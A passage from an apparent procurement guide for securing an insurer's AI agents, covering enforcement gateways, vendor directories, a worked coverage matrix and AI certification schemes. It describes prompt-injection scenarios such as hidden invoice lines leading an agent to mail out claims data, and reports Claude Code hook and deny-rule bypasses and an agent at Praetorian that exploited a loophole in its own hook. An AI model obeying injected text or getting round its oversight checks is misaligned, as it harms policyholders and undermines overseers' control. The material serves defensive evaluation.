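AWS also recommends reducing an agent's autonomy automatically after a security event. For example, when the gateway blocks one of Agent B's e-mails, it could restrict Agent B to drafting e-mails until someone has reviewed the case. This limits the damage without stopping the claims department's work.

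### What enforcement costs

Every check adds delay. Errico rates the delay as very low for kernel monitoring, low for code inside the agent, and medium for gateways and vendor hooks, but gives no measurements for the four designs. With Copilot Studio's limit of one second per check, five tool calls could add almost five seconds to a request in the worst case, which a policyholder in a chat window would notice.

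Over the years, upkeep is probably a bigger burden than delay. Code inside the agent can break when the agent's framework changes, and a gateway needs new rules when someone adds a tool. A shared policy language saves some of this work. Resilient Cyber describes a system by the company Sondera that translates the tool names of four coding agents into common types. One set of rules, written in AWS's policy language Cedar, then works for all four agents.

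Approvals take employees' time and attention. Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, citing Anthropic's data. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Errico suggests grouping similar requests and adjusting the threshold to the risk to avoid overloading reviewers. The insurer could let a handler approve a batch of routine letters at once but show each change of bank details separately.

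The enforcement system also becomes a target. Agent B's gateway would hold credentials and read claims data, and whoever controlled its policies could allow anything. Resilient Cyber describes flaws in Claude Code that show how this can happen. Check Point, a security company, found that an attacker could hide a malicious hook in a software project that would run as soon as a developer opened the project. Another company, Adversa AI, found that Claude Code ignored its users' deny rules when a command had more than 50 parts.

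Resilient Cyber also mentions an agent at the security firm Praetorian that found and used a loophole in its hook. Agent B's account should therefore have no access to the gateway's policies or logs, and a second employee should approve every policy change.

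## Matching products to requirements

The insurer wants a gateway between Agent B and its MCP servers that can enforce the mail rule, R-b. It now has to pick one from a crowded market. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* listed 294 vendors of security for AI agents and language models on 8 June 2026. Of these, 177 were founded between 2023 and 2025. The 214 vendors with public funding data had raised $7.5 billion in total, and other companies had acquired 27 of the 294.

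Prompt Security sells guardrails, red teaming (staged attacks) and governance tools, so it is mapping its own competitors. The total may well be about right, but Prompt Security also chose the categories and sorts vendors by what they say publicly. The map listed 184 vendors under observability and governance and 154 under runtime and guardrails. Those add up to 338, so at least 44 vendors must be in both. The map's categories are therefore a weak basis for a shortlist.

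### What the products do

The map has 14 categories, but a buyer can sort most of the relevant products by six functions.

| Function | What it does | Use for Agent B | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks calls between the agent and its tools | Stops mail that breaks R-b | Connections that go around it |
| Identity | Gives each agent its own limited credentials | Opens one claimant's file at a time | What Agent B writes, and to whom |
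| Guardrails | Inspect text on its way into or out of the model | Catch some hidden lines in invoices | Wordings the filter doesn't recognise |
| Posture management | Looks for unknown agents, excess permissions and risky settings | Finds the credential that covers every claim | An attack already under way |
| Monitoring | Records and analyses what agents do | Raises an alarm when Agent B reads too many files | The first e-mail, which has already gone |
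| Controls built into agent platforms | Permission settings, approvals and hooks | Little, because the insurer built Agent B itself | Whatever the platform's vendor left out |

Vendors use these names loosely. Prompt Security's runtime and guardrails category covers both inspecting content and blocking unauthorised tool calls. A text filter and a product that can stop an agent from sending an e-mail could therefore have the same label, though only the second could enforce R-b.

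The map's information on how each product is deployed is more useful. The insurer could look for products that work as a proxy, which traffic passes through, and skip those that run in an employee's browser. It would have to look elsewhere for most of the controls built into agent platforms, because the map includes only products whose main purpose is security.

### OWASP's landscape and directory

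OWASP publishes a guide to the market and keeps an online directory. The guide, *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026), sorts products by stage in an agent's life cycle and shows which security tasks and threats each one covers. The directory, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project expanded in September, has separate views for generative AI, agents and red teaming. In November 2026 it had 238 commercial and 40 open-source entries, 84 of them under agents. Users can also sort entries by the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, so the insurer could start with products listed for ASI02, tool misuse.

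The guide's entries come from submissions. Scott Clinton, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that OWASP maps the submitted products to risks and mitigations, and that the guide has grown from fewer than 30 products to nearly 200. He calls the result "free of vendor bias". OWASP tells submitters it will review the form for accuracy and reject descriptions that include competitive positioning, but it doesn't mention testing any product.

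OWASP seems to review entries fairly lightly. In its online directory, *AI Security Landscape*, Fiddler AI promises "the industry's fastest guardrails" and Alice claims to have the world's largest dataset of its kind. Both sound like competitive positioning. CalypsoAI still has an entry under its own name, although OWASP (2026) announced in March that F5 had acquired the company. Some listed vendors, such as Straiker and NeuralTrust, also sponsor the project. That doesn't show that OWASP favours them, but the insurer should read each entry as the vendor's own description, which someone at OWASP has looked over. OWASP also states in the directory that the list is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement.

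The directory is still a good place to find names, particularly of open-source projects, because Prompt Security's map covers only commercial vendors.

### The AARM registry

AARM's list of vendors, the *Builder Registry*, is shorter and has stricter requirements for one of its two statuses. Aligned vendors work on the same problem as AARM and can get listed without a test by proposing a change to the registry on GitHub. Conformant vendors have to meet AARM Core or AARM Extended. They work through the testing protocol, compile evidence for each requirement, and submit the package to the working group. AARM tells them to allow up to 14 days for the report.

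Errico writes that, to conform, a vendor must also have customers using the product in production, hold a recognised security certificate, take an active part in the AARM community and commit to further benchmarking. An AI interviewer questions the vendor about each requirement for roughly an hour and counts a "yes" only if the vendor produces a screenshot or document. Members of the working group then review the submission and make the final decision.

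This is much stricter than a directory's check on a product description. But a screenshot of a mail rule shows only that the rule exists, not that it stops the mail. Errico describes conformant status as independently verified, whereas AARM calls it "community-verified" and has no certification body. AARM's description seems more accurate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group* page, the group that reviews the evidence is open to builders of such products, practitioners and researchers.

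Headline figures for the registry can mislead because they combine conformant and aligned companies, and few are conformant. Claw Times, covering a vendor's announcement of 28 April 2026, reported 40 "conformant and aligned companies". On 30 April Errico gave a total of 42, of which only three were conformant: Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal. In June AARM showed five conformant products, while the registry had 57 aligned entries. Airia, which was still listed as aligned in June, announced its conformance on 3 August and said that fewer than ten platforms worldwide had achieved it. Airia benefits if the group sounds exclusive, but its figure is consistent with the five in June and seems to be the latest public count.

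The descriptions of aligned products can mislead too. Assury is listed as aligned, but its entry describes "AARM-conformant policy enforcement". The entry for mcp-tap, an open-source tool, describes capturing and logging MCP traffic but doesn't mention blocking.

The insurer should contact the conformant vendors first, but it shouldn't reject the others, because a good product may be too new to have a certificate, or its maker may not have applied. The insurer should ask each conformant vendor which product and version passed and at which level, and request the report. Runlayer, for example, announced conformance with AARM Extended, which includes the narrow-credentials requirement the insurer cares about.

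### Vendors' own mappings

Many vendors publish a table that links their product to a framework. Palo Alto Networks says it offers mitigations for all ten OWASP agentic risks and gives four examples. Buyers have no example to test for the remaining risks.

Cequence Security co-wrote the CIS guide to MCP and also sells an MCP gateway. Its chief technology officer, Shreyans Mehta, says that the guide "defines what enterprises should do" and that the gateway "operationalizes it" (Cequence Security, 2026). When CIS released the guide, Mehta said that it codified what Cequence had learned from deploying agents at large enterprises, so a close fit between the guide and the gateway is to be expected. Cequence also counts itself among the "three leading voices in AI security" whose agreement it cites in support of its approach.

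Microsoft has a better model in APM, one of its open-source projects. According to the project's *Conformance statement*, automated tests generate the statement, and the build fails if the published copy differs from the new result. Anyone can download the code and run the tests. The tests come from the same project as the code, so they could miss something that matters to a buyer, but the buyer can read them to see what a "pass" means. The insurer could ask each security vendor for the script behind each tick in its table.

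### A coverage matrix for Agent B

A coverage matrix is a table of requirements against products, with the evidence for each cell. The insurer adds a fifth requirement, R-e, under which each query and e-mail must leave a signed record naming the handler who asked for it.

Suppose the shortlist has three invented products. GateCo is a gateway. KeyCo is an identity product that issues a short-lived credential for each query and each e-mail, and signs a record of it. SuiteCo is a suite of guardrails and monitoring. The insurer fills in most of the cells during a trial.

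| Requirement | GateCo | KeyCo | SuiteCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-a. Only one claimant's records while Agent B handles that claimant's document | **Partial.** Database log: stops requests by claim number, misses free-text searches. Version 4.2, claim filter on | **Full.** Database log. Version 2.0, one credential per claim | **None.** Vendor's written answer. Version 7.1, any settings |
| R-b. Mail only to colleagues after Agent B has read several claimants' records | **Full.** Mail server log, including Cc and Bcc. Version 4.2, custom rule | **None.** Mail server log: the mail went out. Version 2.0, any settings | **Partial.** Mail server log: stops only mail with domestic account numbers. Version 7.1, blocking on |
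| R-c. Mail waits if the check fails | **Full.** Mail server log with the policy service off. Version 4.2, "hold on error" on | **Full.** Mail server log with KeyCo off: no credential, so no mail. Version 2.0, default settings | **None.** Mail server log: the mail went out. Version 7.1, no such setting |
| R-d. The weekly summary arrives | **Partial.** Delivery records: three of four arrived. Version 4.2, custom rule | **Full.** Delivery records: four of four. Version 2.0, default settings | **Full.** Delivery records: four of four. Version 7.1, alerts only |
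| R-e. Signed record names the handler | **Partial.** Sample records name only Agent B. Version 4.2, signing on | **Full.** Records from two handlers working at once. Version 2.0, default settings | **Full.** Manual only, untested. Version 7.1, signing on |

SuiteCo got its partial result on R-b with blocking on and its full result on R-d with blocking off. The insurer has to repeat the R-d test with blocking on, because no single configuration produced both results. A vendor that picks the best setting for each requirement can make a product look better than it will be for any customer.

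The version numbers show when a result is out of date. If GateCo releases version 5.0, the insurer should rerun its scripts before relying on the old results. The evidence matters because SuiteCo's "full" on R-e comes from a manual, while KeyCo's comes from records the insurer inspected.

### How a weighted score picks the wrong product

Procurement teams often turn a matrix into a score. For example, they might count "full" as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "none" as 0, and weight all five requirements equally.

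KeyCo: (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 80%

GateCo: (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 70%

SuiteCo: (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 50%

KeyCo wins, although it can't block a harmful e-mail. It controls whether Agent B may use the mail server, but not what Agent B sends or to whom. If a hidden instruction to leak the claims reached Agent B during the storm summary, KeyCo would still issue the credentials to read the claims and mail them out, because Agent B is allowed to do both. KeyCo would also keep a detailed record of the leak.

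Giving R-b more weight is not a reliable fix, because in a weighted score, meeting enough minor requirements can always make up for missing an essential one. If R-b counts double, KeyCo gets 4 ÷ 6 = 67% and GateCo gets 4.5 ÷ 6 = 75%, so the better product wins. But if the insurer then adds five minor requirements, such as a tidy dashboard, and KeyCo meets them fully while GateCo meets them partly, KeyCo gets 9 ÷ 11 = 82% and GateCo gets 7 ÷ 11 = 64%.

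The insurer should therefore apply pass-or-fail requirements first and score only the products that remain. To decide which requirements are pass-or-fail, it can ask whether it would switch Agent B off if a requirement weren't met. It would for R-b and R-c. It would for R-a too, but its own database permissions already limit Agent B to one claimant's records, so the security product doesn't have to. The insurer could tolerate a late summary or an incomplete record for a few weeks, so it can score products on those requirements instead.

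A partial result on a pass-or-fail requirement counts as a fail. SuiteCo fails because it stops only account numbers in one format, so it would let through a list of claimants' names and addresses. GateCo is the only product left. If several products had passed, the insurer could have chosen between them on the other requirements and the price.

The pass-or-fail list should stay short. If the insurer had put all five requirements on it, all three products would have failed, even though GateCo's problems are fairly easy to fix.

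### Overlaps and gaps

The insurer may not need a second product to address GateCo's three partial results. The database permissions cover R-a. One summary didn't arrive because the team leader's new address wasn't on GateCo's list of colleagues, and a daily update from the staff directory would prevent that. The signed records identify only Agent B because the insurer's software doesn't send GateCo the handler's identity with each request. A programmer can change this, and the insurer can then repeat both tests.

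If the insurer also bought SuiteCo, two products would check outgoing mail. If GateCo released a letter and SuiteCo stopped it, a handler might not know where to look for the problem. The insurer would need to give one product control over releasing mail and set the other to alerts only. Some overlap is useful, though, as with the database permissions and the gateway. Two text filters that look for similar phrases would add less protection, because they would probably miss the same hidden instruction.

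Gaps can also appear between two products that seem to complement each other. In the matrix, at least one of GateCo and KeyCo has a "full" in every row. But if KeyCo gives the mail credential to Agent B instead of to GateCo, the agent can bypass the gateway. No cell in the matrix would show this, so the insurer has to test the two products together and give the combination its own column.

Other gaps come from requirements nobody put in the matrix, such as one on Agent B's memory. AARM also leaves gaps, because it supplies only the runtime enforcement in the Cloud Security Alliance's ten-layer reference architecture for governing agents. An insurer with an AARM-conformant gateway would still need to find its unknown agents and manage their identities.

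For Agent A, every cell of the matrix also has to include the agent platform. Gen Digital found that it could block an action on one platform but could not see the same action on another, because the second platform never reported it. More than a dozen such platforms exist, including coding assistants and frameworks for building agents. The insurer can learn little from a trial on Copilot Studio about how the same security product would perform on a different platform.

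### One suite or several tools

A suite can save the insurer a lot of work, because it would have one contract, one support desk and perhaps a single policy language. The insurer may already own a suite for its employees' accounts and laptops, and the vendor will offer to add agents to it. But older products don't always suit agents. In The Stack's *Herding agents*, Brian Delahunty of Google Cloud says many identity tools were designed to track one person's activity. An agent can have both the identity of the employee who built it and privileges someone has lent it for a task. Google Cloud competes in this market, but the insurer can check Delahunty's claim with the two-handler test it used for R-e.

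With specialised tools, the insurer can choose the best product for each job, but it has to connect them and keep them all running. Under R-c, mail waits when a check is unavailable. Suppose GateCo and KeyCo are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Both are available at the same time 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time, so the expected interruption to mail rises from about 43 minutes in a 30-day month to about 86. The insurer could easily tolerate that for claims letters, but with five such products the interruption would be about three and a half hours.

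The line between suites and specialists keeps moving. OWASP lists five former sponsors that larger companies have acquired:

| Specialist | Acquired by |
|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike |
| CalypsoAI | F5 |
| Lakera | Check Point |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne |

A customer of a specialist may therefore become a suite customer without choosing to. A suite may also be several acquired products that are sold under one brand but barely integrated. The insurer should ask SuiteCo's vendor to show one rule working in every module and all the results arriving in one log. If the vendor can't, the insurer would pay for a suite and still have to connect the parts itself.

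Some specialists remain independent and integrate with larger platforms. Zenity, which has raised $125 million, connects its agent security product to Anthropic's Claude Enterprise and AWS Security Hub. This gives customers some of the convenience of a suite, but an integration that only passes on alerts wouldn't help with R-b.

With a single home-built agent, the insurer probably does best with GateCo and the database permissions and firewall it already controls. KeyCo would become more attractive at ten agents, when managing each one's credentials by hand takes too long. The insurer should also keep R-b, written in plain language, and its test scripts outside GateCo's system, so that it can run the same tests on a replacement if GateCo's owner changes or a new version drops a feature.

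## What certificates and self-assessments cover

The insurer can test products for Agent B itself, but for Agent A it has to rely largely on someone else's examination. The vendor might send a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate and a link to the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. Its sales team might call all of these "independent certification", but the term is accurate for only some of them.

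The insurer wants to know whether a policyholder could trick Agent A into paying a refund, which of the vendor's employees can read policyholders' chats, and whether anyone assesses the risks before the vendor replaces the language model. No single document in the bundle answers all three questions.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the most relevant to refunds, because it involves attacks on the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup backed by venture capital, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes what an assessment looks at in each area:

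| Area | What the assessment looks at | What it could mean for Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access, leaks, training on customer data without permission | The vendor doesn't train models on policyholders' chats |
| Security | Attack tests, access controls, monitoring, defences against prompt injection | A hidden line in an uploaded receipt doesn't trigger a refund |
| Safety | Outside testing, monitoring, human review of harmful outputs | An upset policyholder doesn't get dangerous advice |
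| Reliability | Made-up answers and unauthorised tool calls | Agent A doesn't invent a right to a refund |
| Accountability | Named owners, approvals, plans for failures, checks on suppliers | Someone is responsible for stopping a wave of wrong refunds |
| Society | Guardrails against cyber attacks, misuse and threats to national security | Agent A refuses to write malware |

The vendor first chooses which agents to put forward. Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, says most assessments then take four to eight weeks and follow four steps:

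1. AIUC goes through the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps, for example by rewriting a policy or changing the software.
3. AIUC tests the agent for made-up answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and determines whether the agent meets the standard.

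AIUC then issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, describes its role as collecting evidence, writing detailed reports and giving guidance on certification. So it is AIUC, not the auditor, that attacks the agent, after helping the vendor prepare.

Audit firms describe their role differently. Sensiba (2026) says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards company BSI, describes an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. It doesn't mention code, though BSI may well review that too. A written refund policy and the code that enforces it are different evidence, so it's worth asking which of them the auditor saw.

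Vendors often announce how many tests their agents went through. Schellman mentions "thousands of adversarial scenarios", and a wiki page, *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard*, quotes UiPath, which sells automation software, as giving a figure of more than 2,000 risk scenarios. If AIUC had split 2,000 scenarios evenly among the five kinds of problem in step 3, 400 would have concerned unsafe tool calls. For an agent with 20 tools, that might mean 20 attempts per tool. The insurer needs to know how many attempts tried to trigger a refund and how many of those succeeded, which a total doesn't show.

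AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, while the full audit happens once a year. According to Zeltser, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. The vendor could still replace the model the day after a retest. At 4,000 refunds a month, Agent A could then issue about 12,000 before AIUC tested it again.

Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas, where assessment depends on judgement. This matters more for the advice Agent A gives in chat than for refunds. An insurer worried about bad advice would want to see the actual tests in those two areas.

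Sensiba says AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different editions. The July 2026 revision dealt with coding agents, and neither of the insurer's agents is one. A later edition could also fill some of the gaps that OWASP found in its crosswalk.

Certificates are already common enough for the insurer to ask for one. KPMG, which had its own agent system certified, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Fin, like Agent A, is a customer-service agent. In May, Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, announced a certificate for agents that already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate. These announcements show that AIUC issued the certificates, but they don't include failure rates.

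### SOC 2

SOC 2 addresses the second question, about who can read the chats. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, owns the scheme. Licensed accounting firms carry out the examinations, assessing a company's controls over its information systems in up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC reports are much older than AI agents. On *We Get Privacy*, a podcast hosted by Silver and Lazzarotti, the auditor Eric Ratcliffe traces them back almost 30 years, to a standard called SAS 70.

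SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often a year. Suppose the vendor's rule is that employees lose access to the chat database on the day they leave. A Type 1 auditor would check that the rule and a procedure for it exist. A Type 2 auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and find that two of them kept their access for a month.

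The buyer receives the full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. It contains the auditor's opinion, the vendor's description of its system and, for Type 2, each control with the auditor's test and any exceptions. The two late removals would appear in the report even if the overall opinion was favourable. A SOC 2 report is therefore more informative than most certificates, provided someone at the insurer reads more than the opinion.

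The report also lists what customers must do for the controls to work. For instance, the vendor may assume that the insurer removes its former employees' access to Agent A's settings page. If the insurer doesn't, a former claims manager could still raise the refund limit, even though the vendor's report is accurate.

SOC 2 currently covers little of how an agent behaves. Zeltser notes that the risks AIUC-1 targets, such as prompt injection, fall outside SOC 2's scope. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes an October draft with which the AICPA wants to narrow that gap. The draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December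 2027, although auditors may adopt them earlier.

The draft may change reports less than the list of topics suggests. The additions are "points of focus", which explain what to consider under a criterion. Under the present criteria, a company can meet a criterion without addressing every point of focus. If that stays the same, a report under the new criteria could still contain no test of prompt injection. The insurer will have to check the report's list of controls and tests to find out.

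In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The insurer can use the system description to check whether the auditor examined the service that pays refunds.

### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of these systems' business risk (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

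Agent A's vendor can't simply buy it yet. According to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, it is in a pilot phase, and the full launch is expected in early 2027. Until then, a vendor outside the pilot can offer a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate separately, as Fieldguide does.

The work would probably be divided as it is in the two existing schemes, with a licensed accounting firm examining the company's controls and signing the SOC 2 report, and AIUC running the technical tests and issuing the certificate. Schellman and Sensiba are both accounting firms and AIUC-1 auditors, so either could do the audit work for both SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The vendor would then have to explain its systems to one set of auditors instead of two.

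How much a buyer gains from a joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examination depends on whether both parts cover the same system. If the documents are separate, the SOC 2 report might cover the vendor's whole cloud service as it was last year, while the AIUC-1 certificate covers a version of Agent A from this spring. A joint examination could tie the vendor's controls to the agent that AIUC attacked, so the insurer could see in one place that Agent A resisted the attacks and that only eight engineers can change its refund settings. If the two parts keep separate scopes and dates, combining them is mainly a convenience for the vendor.

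### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor from a certification body checks that these meet the standard and that people follow them.

This document addresses the third question. If the vendor's procedure requires a risk assessment before each change of model, the auditor can check the records of the last few changes to see whether anyone did the assessments. A vendor that can produce these records is less likely to replace the model under Agent A without telling anyone.

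The certificate doesn't limit how often Agent A may go wrong. The organisation decides which risks it accepts. A vendor could measure that one in 200 of Agent A's refunds is wrong, record this as acceptable, review the decision every six months and keep its certificate. At 4,000 refunds a month, the insurer would lose money on 20 of them. The certificate wouldn't include this error rate, so the insurer would have to ask for the vendor's record to check whether the rate was too high.

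The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditor mostly reviews documents and readiness, and in stage 2 checks the system in operation. According to *Module 5*, an online course page, stage 2 typically follows stage 1 by one to three months. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full recertification at the end.

The certificate a buyer sees is usually a page or two long, with the organisation's name, the scope and the dates. The vendor also has to keep a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls, shows which ones the vendor uses and gives its reasons for leaving out the others. The statement is worth asking for because two companies with identical-looking certificates can have chosen different controls.

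The Cloud Security Alliance names Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk as early companies to post their certificates in its registry. If Agent A's vendor builds on Anthropic's models and points to Anthropic's certificate, the certificate is evidence of how Anthropic manages its work, but it doesn't cover the vendor's own procedures for changing models.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) lists controls for developing, deploying and running AI systems. The alliance based it on its older matrix for cloud services and links it to ISO 42001, ISO 27001, the NIST AI risk framework and AIC4, a German government catalogue. Coalfire, an audit firm, counts 243 controls. That count may predate version 1.1, which Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* dates to July 2026.

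Vendors report on these controls through a yes-or-no questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. It is part of the STAR for AI assurance programme, and the results appear in the STAR Registry. The programme has two levels, which differ in who checks the vendor's answers.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1, the basic route, as a self-assessment without a third-party audit, so nobody outside the vendor has to check the vendor's answers. Suppose one question asks whether the provider restricts which tools an agent may call. Agent A's vendor ticks "yes" and adds a sentence about its permission system. Anyone can read that answer in the registry, but there is no other evidence to support it.

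A vendor can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) explains that a language model grades the self-assessment automatically. This may well catch empty or evasive answers. But the model checks only the vendor's written answers, not its systems, so a false answer could pass if it is clear and complete.

The wording around the badge can mislead buyers. The alliance says a vendor on the Valid-AI-ted route receives a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification", although it also says that no third-party audit takes place. A vendor could therefore put "STAR for AI certified" on its website without a third-party audit. Below Level 1, the AI Trustworthy Pledge has its own logo, which shows only that the company promised to follow some principles.

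Level 2 involves an auditor. A vendor can extend an ISO 27001 certification, an ISO 42001 certification or both to cover the matrix. It can also have an accounting firm examine the matrix's controls together with SOC 2, which the alliance calls an attestation. For the certification routes, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), a guide from October, requires the auditor who did the certification audit, rather than the vendor, to submit the paperwork.

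Level 2 has changed since it launched. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the first version, launched on 20 November 2025, which used an ISO 42001 certificate and a completed AI-CAIQ. An auditor had checked the management system then, but the vendor supplied the answers about individual AI controls. The alliance now describes the AICM controls as "implemented and assessed" under the ISO 42001 route. For any Level 2 listing, the insurer can ask whether the auditor tested the AICM controls or only the management system.

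### Reading a registry entry

Swarrm, a company that sells records of agents' actions, has had an entry in the STAR Registry since 8 August 2026. Its product could interest the insurer because requirement R-e is for a signed record of each query and e-mail, with the handler's name in the record. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Swarrm AI* (2026) describes the product and includes one document, an AI-CAIQ.

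Swarrm's entry is a Level 1 self-assessment, with no Level 2 certificate or SOC 2 attestation. The phrase "independently verifiable" in its description refers to the agents' activity, since customers can check Swarrm's signed receipts with an offline tool. A hurried reader might take the phrase as a sign of an outside audit, but it can be true without anyone having verified Swarrm.

The limits stated in the description are more useful to the insurer than the listing itself. Swarrm doesn't claim to evaluate whether a model is accurate or safe. It also designed its evidence system not to store prompts, responses or the values in tool calls. Its receipts instead hold cryptographic commitments, which can later confirm that a piece of data is the original, but nobody can read the data from them.

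That protects claimants' privacy, but it limits what a receipt can show after the invoice attack. The receipt could show that Agent B called the mail tool at 10:42 and what the policy decision was. To learn where the e-mail went, the insurer would have to find the message in its own mail server's log and, if Swarrm's tool allows it, match it to the fingerprint. R-e depends on whether the receipt includes the handler's name, and the insurer would have to ask about that too, because the description mentions "relevant operational metadata" without listing it.

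Swarrm's public answers still have some value. A vendor risks more by publishing a false answer than by giving one in a sales call, and the insurer can pick the ten answers that matter most and ask for proof. On Saleme's proposed evidence scale for maturity scores, an unproven answer would count as E1, documentation.

The Cloud Security Alliance's registry entry *Conversational AI* (2025) lists an ISO 42001 certificate at Level 2 and a questionnaire called the CAIQ at Level 1. The CAIQ is the older questionnaire for cloud services, and its questions come from the Cloud Controls Matrix. A vendor of agents can therefore be in the registry without having answered the AI questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ.

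A certificate's date also matters. Alpharun sells AI sales coaching to insurers and other firms. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows an AIUC-1 certificate, version 1.0, "created or renewed" on 21 July 2025. The entry describes annual reviews, so a buyer who finds that date more than a year later should ask about the renewal. Alpharun may have a newer certificate that the registry doesn't yet show.

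### Who approves the auditors

A certificate depends on the competence of the auditor, and the schemes handle this differently.

For ISO 42001, national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. The main one in the United States is ANAB, and BSI holds accreditations from ANAB and its British and Dutch counterparts. Certification bodies must themselves meet ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that Schellman needed eight months to become accredited. The number of accredited firms is still growing, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio's accreditation took effect on 24 April 2026.

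Accreditation isn't compulsory, though, so a company can issue something called an ISO 42001 certificate without it. Buyers can check for accreditation by looking for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate and then confirming that the body's public directory lists the certifier for ISO 42001 specifically.

A SOC 2 auditor must be a licensed accounting firm that follows the AICPA's attestation standards, and it risks its licence if it signs a careless report. Ratcliffe's firm, which audits other companies, hires a competitor to examine it each year.

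AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. It then audited Cresta, a customer-service platform, while AIUC observed, and announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Observing an audit is a sensible way to test an auditor, and probably better than an exam. But AIUC also wrote the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents, and no outside body supervises the scheme the way ANAB supervises ISO certifiers.

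The two systems are easy to confuse. Schellman's own announcement calls the firm an "authorized" auditor of AIUC-1 and mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO 42001. The wiki page that quotes UiPath, however, calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". A buyer who believed the wiki would think that an independent national body had accredited Schellman to perform AIUC-1 audits.

### The schemes side by side

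"Buyer receives" in this table means what the vendor can normally supply, which may take a confidentiality agreement.

| Scheme | Object assessed | Assessor | Frequency | Kind of evidence | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Chosen agents | AIUC for attacks, an auditor accredited by AIUC for controls | Audit yearly, attacks quarterly | Attack tests and inspection of controls | Certificate, plus audit report and latest retest on request |
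| SOC 2 Type 2 | A company's controls over a described system | Licensed accounting firm | Usually yearly | Tests of controls over a period | Full report with exceptions |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Company controls and agents | Probably an accounting firm and AIUC | In pilot, full launch expected in early 2027 | Probably both of the kinds above | Depends on the final offering |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for AI | Certification body, preferably accredited | Yearly surveillance, recertification every three years | Review of procedures and records | Certificate, plus statement of applicability on request |
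| STAR for AI Level 1 | The vendor's answers on AICM controls | The vendor | See the date on the entry | The vendor's word | Completed AI-CAIQ |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | The same answers | A language model | See the date on the entry | The vendor's word, graded for quality | Completed AI-CAIQ and a badge |
| STAR for AI Level 2 certification | Management system and AICM controls | ISO certification body | Follows the ISO audits | Audit, with depth depending on route and date | Certificate and registry entry |
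| STAR for AI Level 2 attestation | SOC 2 and AICM controls | Licensed accounting firm | Follows the SOC 2 examination | Tests of controls | Report and registry entry |

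## Why two vendors' attestations are hard to compare

Suppose three invented vendors offer to supply Agent A, the hosted agent that answers policyholders' questions and pays refunds. VoiceCo has an AIUC-1 certificate for its telephone sales agent, but not for the refund agent it is offering. ShieldCo runs its refund agent behind its own gateway, which conforms to AARM Core. CloudCo has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a self-assessment in the STAR Registry. The insurer's purchasing department wants to know which vendor has the strongest attestation.

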